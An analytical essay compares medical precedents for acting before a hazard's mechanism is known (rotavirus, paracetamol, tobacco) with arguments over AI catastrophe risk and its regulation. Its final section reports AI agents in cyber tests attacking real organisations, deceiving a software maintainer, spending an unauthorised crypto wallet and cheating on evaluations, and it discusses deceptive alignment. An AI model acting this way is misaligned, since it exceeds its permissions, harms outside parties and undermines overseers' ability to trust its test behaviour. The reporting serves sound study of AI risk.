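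Some researchers thought even this was too high. The epidemiologist Lone Simonsen told Genome Biology (2004) that the vaccine seemed to have brought on the condition early in infants who would probably have had it anyway. If so, vaccinated children should later have had fewer cases than other children. In a study of insured children, the two groups had the same risk from the fourth week onwards, which counts against the idea.

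Rotavirus killed only 20 to 40 American children a year, but CDC estimated that it hospitalized more than 50,000. Vaccinating all of the about four million babies born each year would have caused 400 to 800 cases of intussusception. It would also have prevented most of the hospital stays, since the vaccine was 70 to 90% effective against severe disease. On these figures the vaccine did more good than harm even in the United States. But intussusception can require surgery, and healthy babies would have got it from a vaccine doctors had recommended. Parents who heard of such cases might also have refused other vaccines. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the American withdrawal prudent.

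The balance was very different in poor countries, where most of the world's roughly 600,000 yearly rotavirus deaths occurred. With about 130 million births a year worldwide, that was around 4,600 deaths per million babies. A vaccine that prevented only half of them would have saved 2,300 lives per million babies and caused 100 to 200 cases of intussusception. Even if every one of those cases had been fatal for lack of a surgeon, the vaccine would have saved more than ten times as many babies as it killed.

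Yet the American decision took the rotavirus vaccine away from other countries too. The manufacturer had stopped selling it, and a health ministry elsewhere would have had to persuade parents to accept a product that the United States had rejected. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (Schwartz, 2012) describes the effects abroad as foreseen but unintended. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, regulators licensed new vaccines only after eight more years of research, with each vaccine tested on more than 60,000 infants.

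*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* states that the failure to test and use the rotavirus vaccine in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. That is close to an upper limit. Rotavirus killed about 4.8 million children over eight years, at 600,000 a year, so a vaccine that prevented half of the deaths would have saved 2.4 million only if every baby had received it from the start. If it had reached one baby in five, it would have saved about 480,000. Even that figure is uncertain, because nobody had established how well the vaccine worked in the poorest countries, where oral vaccines are often less effective.

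This would not count as a false alarm in a review like the one by Hansen and colleagues, since the evidence of harm was sound. The mistake, if there was one, was treating one country's balance of harm and benefit as decisive for all the others, and knowing the mechanism would not have corrected it.

### Paracetamol and autism

In September 2025, the US government warned about paracetamol in pregnancy after researchers had published strong evidence against the hazard. Seventeen months earlier, Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues had reported on almost 2.5 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. By age ten, 1.53% of the children whose mothers had used the drug in pregnancy had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the mothers reduced the relative risk to about 1.05. An association that small has an E-value of only 1.28, so a very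 weak confounder could produce it.

The researchers then compared siblings whose mother had taken paracetamol in one pregnancy and not in another. The relative risk fell to 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The results for ADHD followed the same pattern. Something the siblings shared, such as genes or the mother's long-term health, probably explained the small association in the wider population.

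Sibling comparisons have weaknesses too. They use only families in which the mother's use changed between pregnancies, and something such as an infection may have prompted the change. The Swedish records also showed only 7.5% of mothers taking the drug, whereas surveys in many countries suggest that about half do. If many users were recorded as non-users, a real effect will look smaller, and this problem can be worse in sibling comparisons. It could hide a small risk but hardly a large one.

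The government relied more on reviews of other studies, most of which had found an association. Supporters of the link also proposed mechanisms, such as paracetamol interfering with hormones in the womb. As with beta-carotene, a correlation and a plausible mechanism both suggested a real effect. But several of the studies asked mothers to remember what they had taken, and few compared siblings.

By late 2026 the evidence against the warning had grown. Khalil's review, the Danish study and the June sibling study all found no added risk. They can't exclude a tiny effect, but Hansen and Tickner's threshold of 67% confidence now looks easy to meet.

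It is less clear whether the warning would count under their definition. A letter to doctors is not a regulation, though the FDA also announced that it would begin changing the drug's label. Either way, some women went without the drug, and untreated fever in pregnancy carries risks. Saccharin's regulators could not have known in 1977 that their rat experiments would prove irrelevant to people, but the officials who warned about paracetamol already had the largest sibling study available and gave it too little weight.

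### The tobacco industry asks for more research

When responses came late, people with something to lose had time to organise. In December 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger reported that cigarette tar painted on the backs of mice had given 44% of them skin cancer. This added animal evidence to studies linking smoking with lung cancer in people. That month the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

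On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that the disease had many possible causes and that the statistics could apply equally to other features of modern life. They also promised to pay for research, and set up a committee to do so under Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist. When an interviewer asked Little in 1955 whether anyone had identified a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, he said nobody had.

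The tobacco industry's position resembled Joseph Berkson's demand for a biological explanation. Berkson's demand was mistaken but respectable, because he was a scientist who believed in it. Documents from later lawsuits show that some people inside the industry did not believe in the position they shared with him.

In February 1953, before the Plaza meeting, the Reynolds chemist Claude Teague surveyed the research for his company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British industry toured American laboratories, including the tobacco companies' own. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer, if "cause" meant a chain of events in which smoking was an indispensable link. By this account, the industry's own experts accepted the causal claim without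 knowing the rest of the chain, while the industry publicly treated the unknown steps as a reason for doubt.

In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with what the public had come to believe. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute wrote in a 1972 memo that for nearly twenty years the industry had created doubt about the charge that smoking harmed health without denying it, and had called for scientific research as the only way to settle the question.

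It is hard to estimate how many people died because cigarette companies did not admit the danger of smoking. The historian Robert Proctor estimates about one lung cancer death for every three or four million cigarettes smoked. Americans smoked roughly 4.5 trillion cigarettes between the *Frank Statement* of 1954 and the Surgeon General's report of 1964, which implies 1.1 to 1.5 million lung cancer deaths, most of them decades later. If the companies had admitted the danger in 1954 and people had smoked 10% less over those ten years, about 110,000 to 150,000 of those deaths would have been avoided. The full number would be larger, because smoking kills more people through other diseases than through lung cancer.

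The 10% is a guess. American cigarette sales dipped in 1953 and 1954, when the cancer reports first made headlines, and then recovered, so people did respond to such news. But many would have kept smoking whatever the companies said, because nicotine is addictive. The estimate also attributes the whole delay to the industry, although governments were slow too. According to Proctor, only a third of American doctors in 1960 thought the case against cigarettes had been established, and no one can say how many of the rest the industry had persuaded. If honesty from the companies had cut smoking by only 2%, it would have prevented between 22,000 and 30,000 lung cancer deaths, which is still over a thousand times the likely number of deaths from the 1976 vaccine.

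The comparison shows how large two mistakes were, but not how often each kind occurs. Smoking was unusually deadly, and about four in ten American adults smoked.

### Telling an honest request from a delaying one

People may ask for a mechanism because they want to understand a hazard or because they want to delay action, and they may use the same words. Their motive is a poor guide to whether an objection is worth testing. Ronald Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but better data could test his objection about inhaling, and by 1964 the data had contradicted it.

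It is useful to ask what evidence would change a doubter's mind. If they name a particular animal experiment or comparison between groups, others know what study to run. The evidence also has to be obtainable. Nobody could ethically assign people at random to smoke for thirty years, so demanding that experiment was in practice a refusal to be persuaded.

A second check on a sceptic's honesty is how they respond when new evidence arrives. Tobacco companies objected that painting tar on mice was not the same as people smoking. In 1970 Oscar Auerbach and Cuyler Hammond reported lung tumours in beagles made to smoke, and the industry disputed that experiment too. An honest sceptic may also find fault with a new study, but should be able to explain why it fails the test they had proposed.

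When someone asks for more evidence before acting, helping to gather it counts in their favour, but less than it seems to. The tobacco industry's committee paid for much respectable science over four decades. Much of it concerned the general biology of cancer and other diseases, and could not have shown whether cigarettes caused them. Paying for research is persuasive only if the results could embarrass the funder and the funder publishes them whatever they show.

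Anyone who asks for a known mechanism before acting should also say what to do in the meantime. They can doubt a proposed mechanism and still support an inexpensive warning while the research continues, which the companies did not do. If they want every measure to wait, they should be willing to name a date or a result that would end the wait.

Some honest people will fail these checks, because early in an investigation nobody may know which experiment would be decisive. They can still admit this and say when they expect to know more. The same questions apply to people who want to act. Alexander put his question to Sencer, the official promoting a vaccination programme. If Sencer had answered it in March 1976, the months without a second outbreak would have counted as evidence.

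## Whether the medical precedents carry over to AI risk

People who warn of an AI catastrophe have faced much the same question that Russell Alexander put to David Sencer about swine flu. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, asked them, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He called the warnings unscientific because their supporters mostly left these questions unanswered.

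He also argued that AI will never decide to kill anyone, because it is code that people build, own and control, with no more wishes than a toaster. That argument is weaker, because something without wishes can still do harm, as arsenic does by causing skin cancer. The risk depends on whether an AI system could do something very harmful that its makers did not intend. Unintended behaviour is common on a small scale. For example, one program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle the same targets for points and never reach the finish line.

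### A test, a model and a justification

On the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, and that about twenty years of discussion had not produced one. The forum thread *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces his words. He contrasted AI with COVID-19 and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, dispute their assumptions and test them against data. He said he did not want to dismiss any idea, and he invited people worried about AI to join the discourse of science.

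According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) objected that the pessimists' arguments have far less peer-reviewed support than arguments about climate change.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage while pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until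 further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement is likely to settle whether one will start.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can usefully put a number on AI risk. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because there have been so many, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules, but there is no useful record or precise model of AI catastrophes. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty by paying for research and monitoring how people use AI. Meanwhile, they prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or a ban on publishing models for anyone to download.

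None of these writers demands that someone specify how the harm would come about before anyone acts. Andreessen wants a test and Cowen wants a model. Narayanan and Kapoor want restrictions on people's freedom to be justified in a way that people who don't share the worriers' assumptions could accept, and they support taking many less restrictive measures now.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* restates this view. It accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argues that a restriction based on harm not yet demonstrated needs a stronger justification, particularly if a milder measure would do.

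There is less recent evidence about the other two, Andreessen and Cowen. In January 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation from June 2023 in which he calls fears of an existential catastrophe misplaced. That suggests the firm is still happy to promote the argument, but it is not a new statement from him. In 2026 Cowen signed a statement, discussed on the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The statement concerns wealth and jobs, so someone could sign it and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

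In September, Yglesias reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that Cowen had been challenging people worried about AI safety to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Investment predictions are a poor test of whether a product is dangerous. Someone who was sure in 1954 that cigarettes caused cancer might still have expected tobacco shares to do well, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

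### The argument from medical precedent

Supporters of early action can answer the mechanism demand with the history of medicine. Their reply has these steps:

1. Doctors and officials were right to act against some hazards, such as thalidomide and smoking, before anyone knew the mechanism.
2. So the lack of a known mechanism is not, by itself, a good enough reason to do nothing about a hazard.
3. Nobody can describe in reliable detail how AI would cause a catastrophe.
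4. So the lack of a known mechanism is not, by itself, a good enough reason to do nothing about AI.
5. AI risk resembles the medical hazards in the other respects that justified acting on them.
6. So governments should act against AI risk now.

The medical precedents support the conclusion that a missing mechanism does not rule out action. To conclude that governments should act now on AI risk, one must also show that it resembles the medical hazards in the other ways that mattered.

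Kit Tempest-Walters's *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which the journal *AI & Society* accepted in July 2026, uses the medical precedent most directly. It cites Snow and Hill, who both reached their conclusions without knowing a mechanism. Researchers similarly struggle to explain how a large AI model arrives at an answer, so Tempest-Walters proposes recording what the model recommends and looking for patterns.

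In an invented example, an AI system advises a bank to refuse a mortgage because the applicant has not been in work for long. A second AI model checks this advice against the bank's policy and against research on lending. The advice fits the policy, but the research shows that a short employment history predicts default poorly once income is stable. The second model therefore gives the advice a low score, which prompts a loan officer to review the advice and override it. A hospital with thousands of such records might learn that 75% of the AI recommendations of a certain kind for cancer conflict with its own policy.

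This is a sensible use of the precedent, because bad advice on mortgages or cancer happens often enough to be counted, and institutions can compare the scores with what happens later. Tempest-Walters leaves that comparison to future research. The proposal is limited to workplaces with written policies, an evidence base and accountable human reviewers, and it does not address catastrophe. Tempest-Walters also calls the method only analogous to epidemiology, mainly because one AI model would be judging another.

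Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, appeal to tobacco for a different reason. They are answering people who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI, such as California governor Gavin Newsom. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to write and follow safety plans. They argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar demands for evidence to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations calling for more evidence and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress writing about AI in 2024, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

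The quotations sound alike, but the similarity is weak evidence of who was right. The doctor was wrong because of what researchers already knew. A year earlier, the Surgeon General's committee had reviewed 36 studies of smoking and lung cancer. But his advice to take no action without reasonably positive evidence would have served Benjamin Spock well in 1956, before Spock told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts.

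### Nobody has counted the harm

Snow, Doll and Hill, and the doctors who linked thalidomide to birth defects all began with people who had already been harmed. They knew roughly how common the harm was and were looking for its cause. AI systems have already contributed to smaller harms, such as scams that use cloned voices, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate a relative risk or an E-value for one.

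Most of Hill's viewpoints also require cases. Strength, consistency, specificity, timing and the biological gradient all describe how cases are distributed, and the kind of experiment Hill had in mind tests whether cases become less frequent. That leaves plausibility, coherence and analogy, which are the easiest to satisfy through imagination.

AI risk is also unusual because people have proposed fairly detailed mechanisms before seeing the harm. In the best-known thought experiment, someone tells a very capable AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and to make more, it takes over the resources people need to survive. In a more worrying version, called deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during testing and does harm once it has enough power. The table compares AI with hazards on which officials or manufacturers acted, or on which IARC reached a verdict.

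| Hazard | Harm observed by then | Mechanism known by then |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Thousands of children | No |
| Smoking, 1964 | Thousands of deaths a year | In part |
| AIDS from donated blood, 1983 | A few suspected cases, and over 1,200 cases of AIDS overall | No |
| Benzo[a]pyrene | No direct study in people | Mostly |
| Swine flu, 1976 | One death | Mostly |
| Damage to the ozone layer, 1978 | None detected | Mostly |
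| AI catastrophe | None | Proposed and disputed |

The ozone layer is a better precedent for AI than smoking is. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who say that scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and that the prediction prompted people to look. The United States banned the chemicals responsible from most aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But by then chemists had worked out the main reactions and could test them in a laboratory. Regulators acted before anyone had observed harm because they had a well-understood mechanism, so the case doesn't support acting when there is neither observed harm nor a known mechanism.

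AI sceptics' request for a mechanism is more reasonable than Berkson's was. Berkson asked for the biology of lung cancer when dozens of studies had already shown who was getting it. If there are no cases to study, much of the argument that AI is dangerous has to rest on an account of how it would do harm, and it is fair to ask which steps of that account anyone has tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a company would discover that a system takes instructions too literally long before trusting it with anything important. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed. A deceptive system might pass those early tests, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, since AI also helps people detect it and developers can look inside their own systems. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception.

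These are good objections to particular stories, but they assume that organisations will test carefully and keep people in control, which is partly a prediction about how competing companies will behave. They also leave open the possibility of a catastrophe that nobody has described, just as Woolley's 1945 experiments with blankets ruled out only one way in which sleeping face down might kill a baby.

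Calling a risk speculative also does not settle whether to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when we don't know whether it exists at all but research could find out. By that definition, the risk of lung cancer from smoking was speculative in 1950, and so was the risk from thalidomide when the first doctor suspected it.

### Models and guesses

Several people on the forum tried to answer Cowen's request for a model. One compared the request to asking, ten million years ago, for a mathematical model of the danger that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. Chimpanzees and sloths lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, so there would have been no trend to extrapolate. Another built a simple model in which AI systems become better at deception than people are at supervising them, and reported that Cowen called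 it cool but "not actual evidence".

Cowen's request for a model of AI risk that people can test against data is partly a request for observed harm, which nobody can supply before the harm occurs. Epidemiologists can choose between models of COVID-19 because they have case counts to compare with the predictions. Modellers of an AI catastrophe have no such data, and their estimates can differ widely. Suppose a catastrophe requires four independent steps. A modeller who gives each step a 50% chance gets a risk of about 6%, while one who gives each step a 10% chance gets one in 10,000.

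Some parts of the mechanism are easier to test. One participant suggested studying what happens when AI systems improve themselves. If the first round of improvement adds 10 points to a system's ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If every round instead multiplies its ability by 1.1, the ability doubles about every seven rounds. Measuring how quickly such gains shrink would help test one common argument for catastrophe, and would give Andreessen evidence that could count for or against it.

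Scott Alexander argues in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that Cowen treats uncertainty about AI's effects as a reason to believe it is safe. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a radically new technology, that an AI catastrophe is one distant possibility among many, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander compares this to the early weeks of COVID-19, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, though nobody had yet studied whether it did.

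Alexander is right that a missing study is not evidence of safety. But doctors in early 2020 also had a close comparison in the 2003 SARS virus, which belonged to the same family as the new virus and had spread between people. People disagree about what to compare AI with, and Alexander gives two possibilities. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. In his telling, about a dozen human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped them out, which suggests a risk near 100%.

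Alexander's own estimate was 33%, and he thinks we should assign a 50% probability to a statement we are totally uncertain about. That rule cannot supply a figure for AI, because it would give a 50% chance to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes: extinction, survival under the permanent control of machines, and neither of these. We cannot conclude from ignorance that AI is safe, or work out how dangerous it is.

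### Testing before anyone is hurt

Drug approval is a stronger precedent for early action than smoking. The FDA must refuse a new drug when in doubt about its safety, even if the drug has never hurt anyone. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that a powerful system is safe.

In 1938, however, Congress first required evidence of a drug's safety before sale because a medicine mixed with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 Americans. Lawmakers knew that new drugs sometimes poison people, even if they knew nothing about a particular new drug.

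Regulators can also test a drug by counting agreed outcomes, such as deaths, in a controlled trial. CAST needed fewer than 1,500 patients to show that encainide and flecainide were killing people. Nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is the loss of human control over the world, so researchers have to test for a proxy, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

Tests that measure a stand-in for the real outcome can mislead, as happened when encainide and flecainide passed the test of suppressing extra heartbeats. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure how harmless AI models are mostly measured the models' general capability. AI testing also raises a concern that drug trials do not. A pill has the same effects whether or not a patient is in a trial, but the worry about deceptive alignment is that an AI system may behave differently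 once the test is over.

The weakness of the tests doesn't justify skipping them, but it matters for a rule that forbids release whenever there is doubt. A drug company can usually remove the doubt by running a trial. If an AI developer has no way to prove that a catastrophe is impossible, the same rule becomes a ban, and its supporters have to justify it as one. Requiring developers to run the existing tests and publish the results is much easier to justify.

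### If there can be no second case

Waiting for victims is a terrible policy if nobody survives the first disaster. The newsletter Transformer made this point during the debate about SB 1047, arguing that people should hope never to have evidence of an AI catastrophe. Grünenthal stopped selling thalidomide because of the children it had already injured, which protected others, but if AI killed everyone, there would be nobody left to protect.

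A good safety record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still have happened 39% of the time. The safety record of past AI systems is even weaker evidence about future ones, because developers keep making AI more capable.

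So waiting for observed harm cannot be a general rule. But a harm is not likely just because it would be irreversible. People can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any new technology, so they need some reason to take one more seriously than another.

The 1976 swine flu programme is the medical case most like AI risk, since officials acted against a disaster that had not happened. They had more evidence than anyone has with AI, because influenza pandemics had occurred in 1957 and 1968, yet the pandemic they feared never came. Critics proposed storing the vaccine, which would have prepared for a pandemic and lost much less if none came, though this plan depended on a second outbreak giving enough warning to vaccinate people.

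### Restrictions that help under one theory and harm under another

Narayanan and Kapoor think broad restrictions on AI would be expensive and would not work for long. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and even that took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, the main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep powerful AI scarce, governments would have to control which models people may publish, and would need more control as the technology became cheaper.

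A restriction that only delays a danger averts less harm than one that prevents it, so the danger must be more probable to justify the restriction. Suppose a licensing system costs 50 units and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. If licensing would prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. If it would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, the probability has to exceed 50%. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about licensing because they expect it to prevent different amounts of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor may be underrating the value of a delay of a few months, though they accept that giving defenders more time to prepare can help.

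Their other objection is harder to answer with medical precedents. Removing the handle of the Broad Street pump would have protected people whether the water contained a microbe or a poison, but a measure against AI risk may help if one theory is true and do harm if another is. For example, concentrating powerful AI in a few closely watched companies might prevent an uncontrollable system from escaping, but it would also give those companies more power, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear misuse of AI more than loss of control over it. The belief that foul air caused cholera did harm in this way when it led London officials to flush sewage into the Thames. If a wrong theory can turn a precaution into a hazard, people need to know at least roughly how the harm would happen before they act.

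The difficulty also affects Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They favour resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, and most of the measures they list would help whichever theory is right. But they also recommend cautiously promoting competition and freely available models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. That advice makes sense only if they think such a system is fairly unlikely or far off, and they have said that nobody has solid grounds for such estimates.

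### Measures that produce evidence

The International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or unnecessary measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The dilemma is less severe for cheap measures that also produce evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules on AI. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help people understand the risks. Their fifteen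 proposals include registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

None of these fifteen measures depends on a particular theory of catastrophe, just as doctors can report a suspected drug reaction without explaining it. Casper and colleagues call the possible downside of registration practically negligible, at worst some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible, but they offer no estimate for all fifteen together, and some, such as outside risk assessments, would cost more. As in medicine, reporting works only after something has gone wrong, so it can warn of a catastrophe only if smaller failures of the same kind come first.

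*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors that Casper and colleagues criticise as too vague, takes a middle position. It calls for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt measures that are hard to reverse. It also calls for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine or other existing tools, and for a plan that sets out in advance which policies to adopt under which conditions. Supporters of this approach have since called for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for outside researchers.

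Transformer compares such a plan with the "if-then commitments" that some AI companies have promised to develop. A company might agree that if a model can replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, it will store the model where terrorists could not steal it. Until a model reaches that level, the company only has to keep testing. This partly answers Andreessen's question about how anyone would recognise the danger zone, and it resembles the advice Neustadt and Fineberg gave about swine flu. Such a commitment works only if the tests can detect the ability in time and the company keeps its promise. Transformer thought governments should make companies adopt these commitments but leave the details open, because too little was known to write them into law.

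Casper and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how to treat uncertain risks, but both groups propose greater transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues found that the United States had fully adopted only one of their fifteen proposals, a government institute for AI safety. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency and auditing, which both supporters and opponents of drastic measures want.

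### The tobacco comparison works against both sides

The history of tobacco makes it tempting to judge an argument by who gains from it. Casper and colleagues point out that the 2024 article did not list the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to AI companies. Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, is suspicious of the people who warn about AI. He compares some of them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because AI executives could gain from rules that keep out new competitors.

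Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also distrusts the AI companies, but from the opposite political direction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts them with the tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He says AI executives talk about future catastrophes to distract politicians from present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control their products. He notes that executives who called for a pause in developing new models in March 2023 did not pause themselves. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about extinction, and Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI law.

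His evidence is mostly a sequence of events, and he presents his account of the executives' motives as likely. People who ignore their own call for a pause may be insincere, or unwilling to stop while their competitors continue. But his essay shows why the tobacco comparison is a poor guide here. Some people in the AI industry play down catastrophic risk and others emphasise it, so a reader who distrusts everything the industry says would have to distrust both positions.

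### What each side can conclude

People who want action on AI risk can argue that not knowing a hazard's mechanism has never been a sufficient reason to ignore it, and that a safe record so far proves little about a disaster that could happen only once. Modest evidence can justify measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, especially if they also produce information. Snow and Hill cannot be used to show that a catastrophe is likely, or to justify a ban or strict licensing. For that, people need evidence about AI itself and some reason to think the measure would work.

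Sceptics can reject the comparison with smoking, ask which steps towards a catastrophe have been observed, and ask what a proposed restriction would cost. But the lack of a model doesn't show that the risk is negligible, and requiring case counts before acting would make it impossible to protect against a single irreversible disaster. Sceptics who ask for a test must also accept that some results would count against them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that careless or deceptive systems will fail early tests and that people will stay in control, the record of AI tests and incidents should increasingly support their view.

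## Grading evidence of AI hazards without a full mechanism

By late 2026, testers and AI companies had recorded enough misbehaviour to apply Hill's viewpoints to the claim that more capable AI agents take unauthorised actions more often. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. People can count these unauthorised actions, although nobody fully understands why agents take them.

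### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

Most of the known cases happened during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its review of 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of the runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the internet, taking 19 actions in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

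Companies have disclosed cases too, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists several. Agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI have also disclosed such behaviour.

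Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Like a count of drug reactions, this total does not show how often such incidents occur.

Controlled tests can measure how often a behaviour occurs. In September AISI published a test in which other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. It counted how often an agent completed a supply-chain attack by tampering with software that other people rely on and that was outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

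Astra is also clearly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol at this kind of work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December AISI described a well-defended simulated network that Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

But OpenAI had tested the same two models and found the opposite. It removed the safeguards it uses for customers, gave the models difficult or impossible tasks, and checked whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

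Two other sets of results also disagree. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) that Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the record. Its Mythos 5 model, which had taken most of the July actions, began the attack again in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat by taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Across developers, more capable models did not cheat more often.

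| Test | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Runs with an unauthorised action on the real internet | Mythos 5: 9 of 43; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35; five other models: 0 of 44 |
| AISI, September | Simulated runs with a completed attack on outside software | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%; GPT-5.5 none |
| Anthropic, October | Replays in which the model began the July attack | Mythos 5 83%; three others 0 to 13% |
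| OpenAI, September | Cases in which the model went beyond its permitted targets | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%; GPT-6 Astra 0% |
| AISI's cheating study, July | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Every model sometimes; no clear trend with capability |

### Why the tests may disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from what the testers counted. The September test's headline figure includes only completed attacks. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. The headline figures would then be roughly 6% and 29%, although both models were equally willing to attack. That can't be the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unauthorised activities more often than the other two models. But the cheating study, which counted attempts, found no trend.

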